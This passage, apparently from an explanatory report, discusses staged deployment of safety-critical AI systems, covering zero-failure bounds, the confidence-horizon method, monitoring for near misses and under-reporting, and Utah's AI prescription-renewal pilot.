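The owner should be a named person with the power to stop the pilot, preferably someone who doesn't gain from continuing it. Once the expiry date arrives, whoever wants to continue the pilot has to justify it. Without an expiry date, a three-month pilot can go on for years because nobody reviews it.

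The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to each event. Suppose one wrong dose gets past the check on the last day of the pilot, and a nurse spots it. The company now has one failure in 3,500 uses, which supports an upper limit of about 0.00135 on the failure rate. A second pilot of 500 uses would then have up to 0.034 expected severe harms, which is over the limit for such harms. If the company leaves the product unchanged, it needs at least 1,240 more trials without a failure before it can again claim a failure rate of at most 0.001. If it repairs the fault, it has a different product and must decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

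### Building confidence from clean use

The stages in the dosing case grow slowly partly because the calculation leaves out how the company built the product. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how much faster use can grow if an assessor has good reasons for confidence at the start, with self-driving cars as the main example.

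An assessor can calculate how likely a system is to get through a given amount of further use without a mishap, instead of estimating its failure rate. Like the zero-failure bound, this method assumes that uses are independent and that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The assessor must also supply P, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults.

If the system does have faults, the method assumes whichever failure rate is worst for the conclusion. Let x be the chance that a system with that failure rate would have got through its past use without a mishap. The chance that it would also get through k times as much future use is x^k. The confidence in a clean future is therefore at least the lowest value, over all x, of

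[P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

With P = 0.9 and k = 3, the lowest value is about 0.95, at x = 0.62. So an assessor with 90% prior confidence who has seen 10,000 clean uses can be 95% confident that the next 30,000 will also be clean. Bishop and colleagues call this period the confidence horizon. If those uses are clean too, the total reaches 40,000 and the horizon extends another 120,000.

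Their results show the prior confidence needed for different horizons:

| Further use, as a multiple of past clean use | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Successful past use can raise an assessor's confidence substantially for short horizons. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence can reach 95%, but only for a fifth as much further use as has already gone well. For long horizons, past use adds hardly any confidence, so the assessor must start out almost as confident as they want to end up. With no past use, the horizon is zero unless the prior confidence is already high enough, so the first few uses need some other justification.

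The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing fleet of cars reaches it sooner than a fixed one. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so it quadruples when the time doubles. With k = 3, one clean year therefore covers three more years for a fixed fleet, but only one more for a growing one. If the factory speeds up, the time left before the fleet reaches the horizon immediately shortens, even though nothing has gone wrong.

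### How far to trust the method

The prior confidence is the weakest part. Bishop and colleagues think high prior confidence is plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places such as mines and factories, but not for cars on public roads. The dosing company might justify 90% for its dose check but not for its language model. Even a perfect check would let through a dose that is in the approved range but wrong for a patient with an allergy, so the horizon would cover only the errors the check is designed to stop.

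For more complex systems, the assessor can instead claim that the failure rate is probably below some very small value. This gives nearly the same results for a short early period. In one example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that there will be no accident during testing. The table gives k = 3, so each accident-free vehicle-month supports three more. One accident-free month with one car justifies three cars in the second month, and if that month is also accident-free, nine in the third. After three accident-free months the cars have done 13 vehicle-months, which supports 39 more, or just over four months for the nine cars. The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres at the assumed mileage.

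Even expert developers can be badly wrong at the start. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software that had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. In the later *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong assessments made before operation can be.

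A single mishap also destroys all the confidence the method has built up. That is reasonable early on, when a mishap would be alarming, but a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have one. Bishop and colleagues recommend the method for the early deployment of such cars and leave the later period to further research. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that confidence can eventually fall even as clean results accumulate, if the assessor is unsure whether the tests are independent. A plausible reason is that a very long clean run starts to suggest that the tests are all alike.

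Koopman, the car safety engineer, raises a more basic objection on Safe Autonomy, arguing that using clean test drives to justify more test drives exposes other road users to undue risk. He says phased releases of software updates have the same problem, and suggests building up confidence in the safety case instead. Bishop and colleagues would presumably agree that the first drive needs a justification, since their method relies on prior confidence. But a company eager to start could easily persuade itself that it has 90% confidence. The dosing company is in a better position because it can run its first 3,000 trials on old prescriptions, with no patient involved.

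### What to monitor

The company has to count uses as well as failures, because ten incident reports after 500 uses suggest a much higher failure rate than ten after 500,000. It should also record the mix of patients and drugs to tell whether the pilot still resembles the trials. Salako and Muhammad describe logging each decision by a car's safety monitor together with the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. With records like these, someone can later work out which version failed and whether the evidence from other conditions still applies.

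Near misses give earlier warning than injuries. Suppose the dose check blocked 1% of suggestions in the trials but blocks 4% on the ward. No patient has received a wrong dose, but either the model has got worse or the patients are different, and the check now has four times as many chances to miss something. The company should investigate before a wrong dose reaches a patient. It is also a warning if nurses override the check or start approving suggestions after two seconds.

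Under-reporting is the main danger once people stop checking every suggestion. If a seriously ill patient gets worse after a wrong dose, staff may blame the illness. If staff notice and report only one wrong dose in ten, 5,000 uses without a report provide no more evidence of safety than 500 carefully checked ones. The company can estimate the reporting rate by having pharmacists review a random sample of uses and count how many of the errors they find were already reported. It can also ask follow-up questions after several months, since some harm appears only after a pilot ends.

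Model updates can also undermine the old evidence. The dosing company may rent its language model from a supplier, which could change it without notice. The contract should fix the version or require advance warning of changes. Before switching, the company can run both versions on the same prescriptions and have pharmacists examine every case where the outputs differ. If it can convincingly show that the new version is no worse, it can keep using the old evidence. But as Zhao and colleagues found for cars, even modest doubt about an update can require more testing than the first version needed.

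The acceptance criteria may also need revising. The guidance reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends that senior managers review at planned intervals whether the criteria are still adequate and whether information from real use is reaching the people who can act on it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing a staged release of medical AI since January 2026. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed professional. The state waived some of its rules to allow this, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's agreement with the company is therefore one of the main controls on the risk.

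That agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), contains much of what belongs in an acceptance record. It covers a fixed list of drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension, and the state can end it at any time. Doctronic must send monthly reports, including any complaints and any harm it becomes aware of. Human review decreases in three phases:

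| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first 250 renewals as applying to each class of drugs, which would be a much more demanding test. If the 250 covered all drugs together and none were dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous renewals would still be 1.2%. After all 1,250 renewals, again with none dangerous, it would be 0.24%. In phase 3, a month with 1,000 renewals would bring only 50 to 100 reviews, so finding no dangerous ones would rule out only a sudden rise to more than 3–6%.

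The review plan lists what Doctronic should measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. The evidence Doctronic offered beforehand was also only loosely related to the task. Its treatment plans had matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations, but those patients had new complaints, and prescription renewals are mostly for long-term conditions. The drug list includes blood thinners, so an error could still be fatal.

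According to the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a physician or other licensed practitioner was still approving every request after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate attack. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

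TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. If the AI had sent out 1,000 such renewals on its own, about 90 would have gone to patients whose physician wanted more information first. Perhaps few of those patients would have been harmed, but the pilot can't show how many because the physicians intervened.

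Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports the most recent figures, which journalists obtained from the state. From January to September there were 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says that its system agrees with physicians 97% of the time and that there have been no adverse events. Even if patients would have reported every harm, no reports from 600 renewals would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to about one in 200. That may be enough to continue a small pilot with physicians available, but it is weak support for having the AI renew prescriptions nationwide.

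People have tried to reopen the decision at least twice. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the agreement was "a controlled test" and that a physician was reviewing every refill. This was a good answer for phase 1, but it won't apply to later phases. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should have to consult patients' existing health records, a question the state could have settled before launch.

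The state has since changed its approach. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a second renewal pilot, run by August AI, that starts with lower-risk drugs and has clearer liability rules, better links to health records and an outside evaluator. These better conditions may be the first pilot's most useful result so far. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that once a health system has adopted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny, another gap, which TechTarget calls "scope creep."

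### When small steps don't help

In the dosing case, a pilot of 500 uses can poison at most 500 patients. Limiting use doesn't limit the harm this way if a single failure could kill a million people, for example by helping someone release a pathogen. To keep the chance of such a failure during 500 uses below one in a million, a developer would have to show that the rate is below one in 500 million per use, which would take 1.5 billion trials without a failure. The developer also couldn't learn from the first failure and adjust, since that failure would be the catastrophe. Restricting access to vetted users may make an attempt less likely, but that depends on who the users are rather than how few there are. For such harms, the developer needs strong evidence before the first use.

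Smaller harms can also add up to a disaster if they happen at once. In an article published with the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Editorial to the 2024 Winter Issue* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before a company can withdraw it. A large power cut that affects traffic signals could confuse hundreds of cars at the same time. Millions of safe miles in which cars had problems one at a time are little evidence of what would happen if many had problems at once. A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first, but it can't cause a large power cut to test how its cars respond.

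Staging also stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer cap the number of uses or enforce an expiry date. If the developer first offered the model through its own service, it would learn how people use the model with safeguards in place, but not what they would do after removing them. The developer therefore has to judge the risk from all the uses anyone might ever make of the model before publishing the weights.
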